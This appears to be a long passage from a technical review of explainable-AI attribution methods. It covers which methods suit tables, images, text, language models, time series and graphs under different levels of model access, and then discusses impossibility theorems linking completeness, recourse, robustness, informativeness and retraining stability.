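When two calculations should give the same number, a disagreement between them points to a mistake. Integrated gradients with 20 steps should match integrated gradients with 300 steps, and sampled Shapley values should match exact ones that use the same definition of "absent". When the methods calculate different quantities, such as a gradient and a Shapley value, rerunning the programs will not resolve the disagreement, and the team has to decide which quantity to report.

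## Which methods the data and the architecture allow

The proctoring score has two named inputs, a short formula and a slope at almost every point, so nearly every method could run on it. Most real models lack at least one of these. A credit model made of decision trees has no usable slopes, an image classifier takes pixels instead of named inputs, and a model behind a web interface has a formula its users can't see. The methods a team can use therefore depend on its access to the model, what counts as a feature in its data, and what it means to remove a feature.

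### Levels of access

Many companies can only send inputs to a vendor's model and read its outputs. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, anchors and gradient-free counterfactual searches work with only this access. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends LIME or RISE for closed models that analyze microscope images of tissue. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average score over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

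The choice of method also depends on what the model's interface returns. Occluding a feature can lower the predicted probability of default from 0.9 to 0.6, but an interface that returns only "reject" shows no change. Anchors and counterfactuals still work, since they depend only on the decision. Marginal Shapley values also require a sample of typical inputs, which the vendor may not share.

Input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need a backward pass through the model. This usually requires having the weights, although a platform could return gradients and keep the weights hidden. Grad-CAM, relevance propagation, concept scores and attention weights also require access to the inner layers. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, place two newer techniques, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, in this group and recommend them for developers only.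 Circuit tracing looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, and sparse autoencoders break a layer's activity down into separate patterns.

Even with full access to a model, a team may have to adapt its software. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests eleven attribution methods on language models that match social media posts with fact-checked claims. The methods need different layers and gradient settings. The user also has to name the layer that turns words into vectors, because it differs between model families.

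### Tables

In a table, a feature is usually a column, such as income or existing debt. A program can remove a feature by replacing its value with a reference value or with values from other rows, as the various versions of Shapley values do, or by deleting the column and training a new model without it.

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, long dominated prediction on tabular data and, according to *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), remain strong baselines. Gradients are useless for explaining them because each tree compares features with thresholds and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. Suppose a tree adds 0.3 to an applicant's risk if debt exceeds 20,000 euros. At 24,000 euros, slightly more or less debt leaves the risk unchanged, so the gradient is 0. At the threshold, the risk jumps and the gradient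 is undefined. Debt therefore gets a score of 0 even if it decided the application. SmoothGrad averages gradients that are also 0, and integrated gradients adds up zeros along its path and misses the jump, so completeness fails.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values work on tree models because they compare outputs at points far enough apart to detect jumps in the output. The fast exact calculation of Shapley values, however, needs access to the trees' structure. Counterfactuals also work if the search doesn't rely on gradients. Neural networks for tables have usable gradients, but these suit numerical columns better than categories. If a column codes owners as 0 and renters as 1, the gradient at 0 measures the effect of a tiny increase, though the column can only be 0 or 1.

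When only the model's outputs are available, computing Shapley values can take many predictions even for a table with few columns. Eight columns have 256 subsets, and if Kernel SHAP uses them all with 150 background rows, one explanation takes about 38,000 predictions. A tree ensemble can make these quickly, but a larger model may not.

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a company's labelled training table and the new rows together as input and predicts in a single forward pass, without first being fitted to the table. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that it outperforms all previous methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) says only that tabular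 foundation models frequently rival or surpass tree ensembles.

Because the training table is part of TabPFN's input, deleting a column from it has the same effect as training a new model without that column. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, use this to compute Shapley values with one forward pass per subset of columns. For a training table of n rows, m rows to explain, M subsets and L background rows, the work grows with

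(n² + nm)M if the program deletes columns, and n² + nmML if it fills them in.

Rundel and colleagues conclude that deletion takes less computation than filling in if m is about as large as n, as in an audit of many cases. For a single rejected applicant, filling in can take less. With n = 1,000, M = 256 and L = 150, deletion takes about 256 million units of work and filling in about 39 million, provided that all the filled-in rows fit into memory at once.

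Deletion also changes what the scores mean. As with conditional Shapley values, a column that the full model ignores, like the noise meter, can get credit because it carries some of the same information as a deleted column. An auditor who wants to know which columns the full model uses should fill in values instead of deleting columns.

These models differ in how much their inner layers reveal about columns. According to *Closing the Context Gap*, TabPFN v2 uses one token (the unit a transformer processes) per table cell, while TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabFM, use one token per row. Attention weights between rows may hint at which past cases influenced a prediction, but they can't show which columns did.

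Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, found that Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds on average to explain 50 rows from a small tabular foundation model, using 150 background rows. Building Shapley values into the model cut the time to 0.06 seconds. They limited the comparison to tables with few columns because wider ones would have taken too long.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN to estimate conditional Shapley values for other models. TabPFN's estimates were especially accurate for models with smooth outputs. For models whose outputs jump, tree-based estimators did slightly better but took much longer.

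### Images

A single pixel means little, so most perturbation methods score larger units, such as regions of similar pixels or the squares of a grid. In pathology, software can first outline cells and glands and pass measurements such as cell density to the model. Innani and colleagues reserve SHAP for such pipelines because the numbers a network computes from a raw image patch mean nothing to a pathologist.

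An image has no pixel value that means "missing". Painting a patch black may change the prediction because the tissue images used to train the model contain no black squares. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the patch or filling it in from neighbouring tissue. Each method removes different information. Blurring, for example, removes the patch's texture but keeps its colour.

Grad-CAM needs a layer that keeps the spatial layout of the image. Convolutional networks provide one, since each cell of a feature map responds mainly to the area at the corresponding position in the image. Grad-CAM cannot use a later layer that merges all the cells into one list of numbers, because that list no longer corresponds to positions in the image.

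A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each by a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels then gives 196 tokens, which a programmer can arrange in a 14-by-14 grid and treat as feature maps. But every layer exchanges information between all the squares, so a token in a late layer may no longer mainly describe its own square. Many vision transformers compute the prediction from one extra token. The outputs of the other tokens in the last layer then have gradients of 0, so the programmer has to choose an earlier layer to avoid a blank map. Removing a square is easier than in a convolutional network, because the program can leave out its token.

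Whole-slide images in pathology have billions of pixels, so a method that works well on photographs can require too much computation to use on them. RISE needs thousands of forward passes per slide. Innani and colleagues report that relevance propagation, integrated gradients and RISE often take hours per slide, so most researchers use Grad-CAM or attention maps instead, which are faster but less faithful.

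Counterfactuals suit tables because a table has few features, each with a name and often a unit. An applicant can understand and dispute "20,000 euros of debt instead of 24,000". Searching for a counterfactual to an image tends to return a picture that looks identical to the original, because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. In a linear score with ten inputs that run from 0 to 1 and have a weight of 0.1 each, raising the score by 1 means moving every input across its entire range. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Even if each has the same range and a weight of only 0.002, shifting every input by 0.0033 in the right direction raises the score by 1, and that shift is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

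Deep networks are often vulnerable in a similar way, and researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. A counterfactual search that minimises distance finds them. The result is faithful, because the model does decide differently, but the user can't see the change or act on it.

The usual remedy is to search only among pictures that a generative model can draw. If G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, the search minimises

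ℓ(f(G(z)), t) + λ h(G(z), x)

over z instead of over the pixels. The counterfactual may then show a visible change, such as a larger shadow on a lung. However, it now depends on two models. If G cannot draw the hospital's printed label, the search will not reveal that the classifier relies on it. Innani and colleagues also warn that realistic counterfactual tissue is hard to generate without violating biological constraints.

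### Text and the dispute over attention

A feature in a text can be a token (a word or part of one), a word, a sentence or a whole document. A program can remove a feature by deleting it, as *ContextCite* does with sentences (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), by replacing it with a mask token, as *ProxySPEX* does (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), or by blocking the model's attention to it, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). The choice can affect the scores. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. A mask token leaves a visible gap, which only some language models have seen throughout their training.

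Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all apply to text. Gradient methods need an adjustment because a word can't change slightly, so they take the slope with respect to the vector that represents the word and combine the slope's components into one number. Counterfactuals are easier to read in text than in images because any edit is visible. But swapping words freely can produce nonsense, so here too a generative model may have to propose the edits.

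Scores for single words also miss combinations such as "not bad". A text of 100 words contains more than 75 million groups of five, too many to test one by one. The SPEX algorithm searches for the important groups with about 20,000 model calls, and a later method by Butler and colleagues needs about a tenth of that. The later method masks random sets of words, fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important combinations from the trees. This works because important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. In their tests, when a group ranked among the most important, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one member did too. They also apply the method to image patches in a vision transformer.

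A transformer updates each token with information from other tokens, in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. The model already computes these weights, so a program can simply plot them over the text as a saliency map. Researchers have questioned the faithfulness of such maps since 2019. According to Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's summary, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agree poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that altering the weights often makes little difference to the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights do predict the effect of setting one of them to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

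These results do not prove that attention weights are irrelevant, because the original weights may have produced the output even if a different set would give the same one. But a reader can't conclude from a high weight that the model needed the word. A weight also describes how much of a token's vector the model passes on, and after a few layers that vector contains information from other words. Combining the weights is a further problem in large models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

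Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that simply averaging attention over all heads does quite poorly on some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. Their own method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by removing random parts of the input and measuring the effect. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Each explanation then takes less than half a forward pass and is about as accurate as those from methods that need at least 32 passes per response. Compared with a method that uses 32 passes, AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 explanations. Attention weights therefore do contain information about which words matter, but extracting it reliably took removal experiments, which attention maps were supposed to make unnecessary.

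### Large language models

When a language model answers from documents in its prompt, users often want to know which passages led to the answer. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, calculates how probable the original response is without them, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 calls were enough because only a few sentences mattered, while leaving out one sentence at a time would have taken 98 calls. *AttriBoT* (2024) computes leave-one-out scores on a smaller model, which is faster but somewhat less faithful.

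ContextCite needs the probability that the model assigns to a response supplied by the team. Many interfaces return only generated text. With these interfaces, a team can instead delete a passage from the context, generate a new answer and compare it with the original, but rewording and random variation make the comparison less precise.

The scores show what influenced a response, which isn't always what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the answer. A sentence that supports the answer can get a score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studies this second case by fine-tuning models on a body of text and comparing the rankings of passages before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical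 rankings, four methods reached only 0.36 to 0.43 for Llama 3 8B.

Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because they judge whether the knowledge in a passage contributed to the answer. ContextCite measures whether the text contributed, and by that measure a score near zero is correct. The same redundancy gave both proctoring signals a score of 0 under occlusion, but here one of the two sources is in the model's weights, where no edit to the prompt can remove it. Someone may still need a low-scoring passage to check the answer, so a low score is not a reason to discard it.

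Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate attribution further. If a prompt mentions 3 boxes of 12 pens and the model writes "36 pens" before working out a price, the final answer may depend directly on "36" and only indirectly on "12". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that common methods count only the prompt's direct influence and so miss the indirect part. It proposes linking each generated token to the tokens before it in a graph, then tracing influence along the paths back to the prompt.

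The easiest explanation to obtain is the model's own, since a user can ask for its reasons with one extra call through any interface. The reply usually reads well, but it is newly generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. Each token depends only on the ones before it, so reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the answer, though it might have given the same answer without them.

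A team can test these stated reasons in the same way as other explanations. If the model names a passage as its reason, the team can delete the passage and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also apply AT2 to a model's written reasoning to find out which parts affected the final response.

### Time series and graphs

A ten-second heart recording from twelve leads, at 500 measurements per second, has 60,000 values. Removing one value changes almost nothing because its neighbours are nearly the same, so segments, channels or frequency bands make better features. Zero is rarely a neutral replacement, since a flat line in a heart recording is itself alarming. A program can interpolate across the segment or replace it with one from another recording, but interpolation may erase the spike that mattered.

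Gradient methods work on neural networks for time series, and Grad-CAM works on convolutional ones, whose feature maps run along the time axis. Counterfactuals have the same problem as on images, since a search over single values can spread tiny changes across the whole recording. The change stays visible if the search instead replaces entire segments with segments from real recordings for which the model made the other prediction.

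In a graph, a feature can be a node, a link between nodes or an attribute of a node. Deleting an account from a payment network also deletes its transactions, while blanking the account's attributes keeps the transactions, so the two tests give different results. Deleting a bond from a molecule may leave a structure that cannot exist.

Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node with information from its neighbours. With three layers, the prediction for a node can depend only on nodes up to three links away, so an explanation method has to search only that part of the graph. Gradient methods and Grad-CAM also work on these networks, with nodes in place of image regions. A link either exists or doesn't, so gradient methods have to give it an artificial strength between 0 and 1. Many explainers learn these strengths for all the links together and keep the strongest links. A counterfactual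 explanation may be the smallest set of links whose deletion changes the prediction, which is easy to understand as long as the remaining graph could exist.

### The constraints side by side

In the table below, a call is one forward pass. The compute figures are for one explanation and are only typical, since most methods let the user trade accuracy against speed.

| Data | Architecture | Access needed | Usable methods | Typical cost |
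|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Tree ensemble | Outputs; the trees for fast exact Shapley values | Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, anchors, gradient-free counterfactuals | One call per column for occlusion; about 38,000 predictions for Kernel SHAP with 8 columns and 150 background rows |
| Table | Neural network | Outputs or gradients | The same, plus gradient methods | 1 backward pass for gradients; 20 to 300 for integrated gradients |
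| Table | Tabular foundation model | Outputs and the training table | Shapley values by deleting or filling in columns, gradients if available, counterfactuals | One call per subset of columns if the program deletes them |
| Image | Convolutional network | Outputs for LIME and RISE; inner layers for Grad-CAM | Gradient methods, Grad-CAM, perturbation; counterfactuals with a generative model | 1 forward and 1 backward pass for Grad-CAM; thousands of calls for RISE |
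| Image | Vision transformer | As above | As above, with Grad-CAM on an earlier layer | 196 calls to occlude each square of a 14-by-14 grid |
| Text | Transformer classifier | Outputs, or gradients at the word vectors | Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, gradient methods, word edits | One call per word for occlusion; about 2,000 for combinations among 100 words |
| Text | Large language model | Probability of a given response | Context attribution | 32 calls or more; one per sentence for leave-one-out |
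| Text | Large language model | Weights | Learned attention scores, gradient methods | Under 1 call after about 64,000 for training; 1 backward pass for gradients |
| Text | Large language model | Generated text only | The model's stated reasons, new answers with passages removed | 1 call for reasons; one new answer per removed passage |
| Time series | Convolutional or other neural network | Outputs, gradients or inner layers | Occlusion of segments, gradient methods, Grad-CAM on convolutional layers, segment swaps | One call per segment for occlusion; 1 backward pass for gradients |
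| Graph | Graph neural network | Outputs or gradients | Deletion of nodes or links, gradient methods, learned link strengths, counterfactual deletions | One call per link for deletion; often hundreds of backward passes for learned strengths |

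## Proofs about which properties exclude one another

Researchers have proved that no explanation method can have certain combinations of properties. These impossibility theorems cover every method that fits their definitions, including future ones. A bank that trained its own credit network can run nearly every method in the table above, but it may still be unable to get all the properties it wants. The theorems hold only under their assumptions, so a team whose model violates one of them may still find a method that meets all its requirements.

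### Accuracy near the input and accuracy elsewhere

Local attribution methods look very different from each other, but *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight of them do the same job. LIME, C-LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, input gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all replace the model f around an input x₀ with a simple function g:

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

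G is the set of simple functions, usually linear ones. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the range of changes ξ) and their loss ℓ, which measures how badly g matches f. SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same Gaussian noise, but SmoothGrad matches the slopes of g to those of f, while C-LIME matches the outputs. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by a random factor, while LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme, because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

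Let d be the error that even the best function in G must make on at least one input. The theorem is that any explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood of x₀. The proof uses the input where g* has its largest error, which is at least d by the definition of d. The straight line from x₀ to that input is the second neighbourhood.

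For the exam software's score, min(1, x₁ + x₂), the linear function with the smallest maximum error is 0.25 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. It is off by 0.25 at (0, 0), at (1, 1) and wherever the signals add up to 1. The gradient at (1, 1) gives the constant function 1, which is exact wherever the signals add up to at least 1 but off by 1 at (0, 0).

This result is weak because the second neighbourhood may include inputs that nobody asked about, so a team that cares only about small changes loses nothing. But a team can't ask for the most accurate method without specifying which changes to the input it cares about. The results of accuracy tests also depend on how the input is changed. On a network that predicts life expectancy, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when those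 features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when noise was added to them.

To choose among the eight methods, the paper proposes, as a minimum requirement, that the explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. Suppose each 1,000 euros of debt adds 0.01 to an applicant's risk. For a debt of 24,000 euros, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give 0.01. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and occlusion give 0.24, the weight times the value. Both numbers are correct, but only 0.01 is the change in risk from another 1,000 euros of debt. Methods that switch features on and off can also miss how the model behaves between those two settings. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion gives the feature a score of 0, although the function rises to 1 halfway between them.

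The resulting advice is to use the noise-based methods for continuous features and the on/off methods for binary ones. None of the eight methods meets the requirement for features with several discrete values.

### Scores that add up and questions about small changes

Teams often prefer SHAP and integrated gradients to plain gradients because the scores add up to something meaningful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show what this costs. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

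- Completeness, as above: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is an average if the baseline is a whole dataset.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but a method that has both cannot reliably answer questions about nearby inputs, such as whether an applicant's risk would rise or fall with slightly more debt. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

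A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is a debt of zero, with a risk of 0.2, and the applicant owes 24,000 euros and has a risk of 0.6. Completeness forces the score for debt to be 0.4, the difference between the two risks. In model A, risk rises steadily with debt, including beyond 24,000 euros. In model B, it rises to 0.7 at 20,000 euros and then falls, passing 0.6 at 24,000. The score is 0.4 in both models, even though a little more debt would raise the applicant's risk in A and lower it in B.

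Any rule that looks only at the score must therefore give the same answer for both models. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, which is also what a coin flip achieves. In the language of statistical tests, the theorem reads

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each term is the chance of a correct answer on the least favourable model. To extend the argument to many features, add a function of each further feature to the model. Linearity guarantees that the score for debt stays the same. The full proof takes any behaviour near the input, continues it in a straight line out to where the baseline lies, and picks the slope of that line to produce any score it likes.

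The proof requires a feature that varies continuously, a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to behave in this way. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores can be used to answer the question.

A score of zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But a function that rises and then returns to its baseline value also gets a score of zero, even though it may be steep at the input being explained.

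Training may not produce the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They take the functions axⁿ − x, draw a from a normal distribution and explain the output at x = 1. For a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose average nth power lies between 1/2 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for at least 28% of the functions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanations show in which direction a feature moves the output for nearby inputs, and whether the output is sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

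These tests suit local methods because both questions concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP would do better on a question about how the applicant differs from the average applicant. Still, the experiments show that the theorem applies to both trained and contrived networks.

For a question about nearby inputs, the most reliable approach is to try nearby inputs. Suppose a score can change by at most L per unit of a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that n random queries within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

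1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

as long as the effect isn't at the very edge of the range. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries. A bank that wants to know what 1,000 euros more debt would do needs only one.

### Recourse and input robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness. For a rejected loan applicant, recourse means advice that leads to a loan, and robustness means that the advice doesn't reverse if her income differs by one euro.

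The definitions of useful advice and robustness are both lenient. A user can move at most a distance δ from her present input. If some input within that range has a good enough outcome, the vector of scores must point towards such an input. The vector's length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, any of them will do. For robustness, the scores may change quickly as the input changes, but they may not jump.

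A user with score f(x) = x² wants to raise it by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving right is enough only if x is at least −0.25, and moving left only if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If the attribution changes continuously with x, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work. The general proof extends this to any number of features by placing a function of this kind along a line in the feature space.

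SmoothGrad has a proven robustness bound, so on some models it must fail to give useful advice. For the model x², it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though increasing or decreasing x would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a realistic setting, where a website accepts a portrait only if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photo, in which the person and background were equally bright, gradient methods scored every pixel 0, one version of LIME gave every pixel the same positive score, and SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score. Following the LIME or SHAP scores would mean brightening or darkening the whole photo, which leaves the contrast unchanged.

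Counterfactuals have the opposite weakness. The nearest one always gives useful advice if there is any to give, so on some models its advice must change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Suppose a second version of the exam software raises the alarm only if both signals are at least 0.5. For a student with a face signal of 0.80 and a voice signal of 0.81, the nearest input that raises no alarm has a lower face signal. If the two values are swapped, it has a lower voice signal. Exact ties between the signals are rare, but every student near a tie has a close neighbour who is advised to lower the other signal.

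The original software, which raises the alarm when the signals add up to 0.5, doesn't have this problem. The inputs that don't trigger the alarm form a triangle, which is convex because a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the inputs that give the desired outcome form a convex set and the user may change any feature, the nearest counterfactual is unique and moves without jumps as the input changes. All linear classifiers meet the convexity condition, but most neural networks probably don't.

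If the model doesn't qualify, the team can report every option at once, for example "face the screen more or remove the voice". This set of options can change gradually, without the abrupt changes that a single recommendation has to make. If the team can give only one recommendation, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize useful advice over robustness, since the explanation's purpose is to give advice. In terms of the six properties that Krutský and colleagues list, this favors actionability over robustness.

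### How much one explanation reveals about the model

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless, such as "Your risk is 0.9 because the model gave you a risk of 0.9." Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, look for a definition of an informative explanation that excludes such statements.

Imagine an auditor who knows only that a model belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. After she sees one prediction, a smaller set of candidates remains, F_predict. After she sees the explanation, the candidates narrow to F_explain, the functions that agree with both. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. They measure the complexity of a set of functions F by its Rademacher complexity:

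R_n(F) = the average of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i)

The x_i are n random inputs and the σ_i are random labels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value is high if, for almost any set of labels, F contains a function that fits them. After an informative explanation, the remaining candidates fit random labels less well than before, so the auditor has learned something about how the model treats other inputs.

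An explanation has to rule out more than a few candidate models. For a decision tree, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set does.

For gradients over all differentiable functions, the proof again bends a function. It starts with the function in F_predict that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny area around the applicant until its slope there matches the explanation. The area can be small enough to contain none of the n random inputs, so the fit is unchanged. The bent function belongs to F_explain, so the complexity is also unchanged.

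Although SHAP averages over the whole dataset, its scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can enclose each random input in a region so small that it barely affects the average and contains no inputs that share a feature value with the applicant. The tree can then fit any labels for the random inputs and still produce the required scores.

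| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limit on both slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Counterfactual from a local search | All differentiable functions; trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit; functions with a limit on slope, if the user also gets the score at the counterfactual |
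| Anchor with a precision of 100% | – | Even trees of any depth |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | Even all differentiable functions and trees of any depth |

The last two rows describe explanations that guarantee something about a whole region. If the nearest counterfactual is 4,000 euros away, every applicant closer than that to the original applicant gets the same decision. Practical search programs usually return a nearby counterfactual without proving it is the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee.

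The positive results use the same idea. Suppose an applicant with 24,000 euros of debt has a risk of 0.6, and the gradient is 0.02 per 1,000 euros. These two values alone don't determine the risk at 20,000 euros. If the developer also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each 1,000 euros, the risk there must lie between 0.512 and 0.528. The guarantee need not cover the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with limited slope, gradients become informative if they come with a radius within which they change only slowly. Input robustness makes explanations easier to follow, and a proven bound on it also provides information about the model.

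One objection to the definition is that it concerns how the model treats other inputs, while an applicant asks about her own. For an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP gives the exact contribution of each of her features relative to that feature's average contribution. If each function is a tree of unlimited depth, this explanation is uninformative under the definition, because the next applicant's contributions could be anything. The explanation may satisfy her, but it should not satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age across all applicants. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods query the model on other inputs, so it is fair to ask what the explanations reveal about the model's behavior on those inputs.

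The definition also classifies explanations only as informative or uninformative. Any limit on curvature, however loose, makes gradients informative over the functions that satisfy it. Similarly, a sum of 500 trees with six levels each can be rewritten as one tree with at most 3,000 levels. An auditor who knows only this limit may learn almost nothing from SHAP, yet it still counts as informative. Günther and colleagues name measuring how much an explanation reveals as the next step. Until someone does this, their result is a good reason to ask for guarantees alongside an explanation, but a team can't use it to determine how strong those guarantees must be.

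### Retraining stability and correlated features

The theorems so far concern one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues ask what happens if a team trains the model again. Their theorem covers collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for the other, like income and debt-to-income ratio in their credit example. A ranking of such features by overall importance cannot have all three of these properties:

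- It is faithful: it orders the features as the model does.
- It is stable under retraining.
- It is complete: it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This is a different meaning from completeness in SHAP.)

The proof takes four lines:

1. Two equally accurate models exist, of which A relies more on income and B relies more on the debt ratio.
2. A faithful ranking puts income first for A and the debt ratio first for B.
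3. A stable ranking is the same for A and B.
4. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, so it is wrong about A or about B.

The result depends on the first line, which researchers call the Rashomon property. It holds if the two features are statistically interchangeable, because then only chance determines which one the training algorithm picks up first. If income is slightly more predictive than the debt ratio, the order will flip less than half the time, and if the difference is large enough, it will hardly flip at all.

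The gap between the two scores depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The feature used first absorbs most of the shared information, leaving little for the other. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 for one of 0.9. With the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops redundant features, the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, the trees train separately, and the two scores get closer as the number of trees grows.

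These figures are less certain than the four-line proof. The boosting formula assumes, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and the researchers added a correction factor to match what they observed. They checked 305 theorems with the proof software Lean, which protects against errors in the derivations but can't show that the assumptions hold for real models.

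Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets they surveyed. They consider this a lower bound because the survey's statistical power was only 32% at its 10% threshold. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show what share of the rankings within a dataset is unreliable. Switching from marginal to conditional Shapley values doesn't help if both features have the same causal effect.

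The remedy they propose gives up completeness. The team trains at least 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance, and reports a tie if the difference between two features is too small compared with its variation. The test statistic is

Z = average difference / (spread of the differences / √M)

for M models, and a value below 1.96 counts as a tie. If income leads by 0.02 on average with a spread of 0.1, 25 models give a Z of 1, which is a tie. With the same lead and spread, 97 models would be enough to put income first. Interchangeable features have no true difference, so more models won't separate them reliably. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging brings the share of flipped rankings below 1%.

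The averaged ranking describes 25 models, but a bank usually deploys one. If that model relies almost entirely on income, the bank gives a rejected applicant a false explanation when it says that income and debt ratio are tied. A team can avoid this by deploying the average of the 25 models. Shapley values are built from sums and differences of model outputs, so if every calculation uses the same background data, the averaged model's values for a single prediction are exactly the average of the 25 models' values.

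A team may also not need retraining stability. An applicant who asks why the current model turned her down should get the reason that applies to that model, even if training with another random seed would have led to a different one. Stability matters if the bank retrains every month and its reasons have to stay consistent, or if someone draws conclusions about the world, such as that income drives defaults. It also matters for fairness audits, because an auditor's finding about whether a proxy for ethnicity outranks income may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

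Another option is to score related features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can. The bank could give income and debt ratio one joint score and tell the applicant that her finances counted against her, without claiming to know which of the two was responsible.

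### What a simpler model can and cannot fix

Apart from the theorem about retraining, these results show only that a rich class of models contains some in which the properties conflict, not that a particular bank's network is one of them. They are still a reason to doubt any promise that a method works on every model. A team can either test its own model or build one from a class in which the conflict can't arise.

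In the extreme case of a linear model, a linear explanation can match the model everywhere, attributions correctly describe the effects of small input changes, and the nearest counterfactuals change continuously with the input. One prediction and its gradient also determine the whole function.

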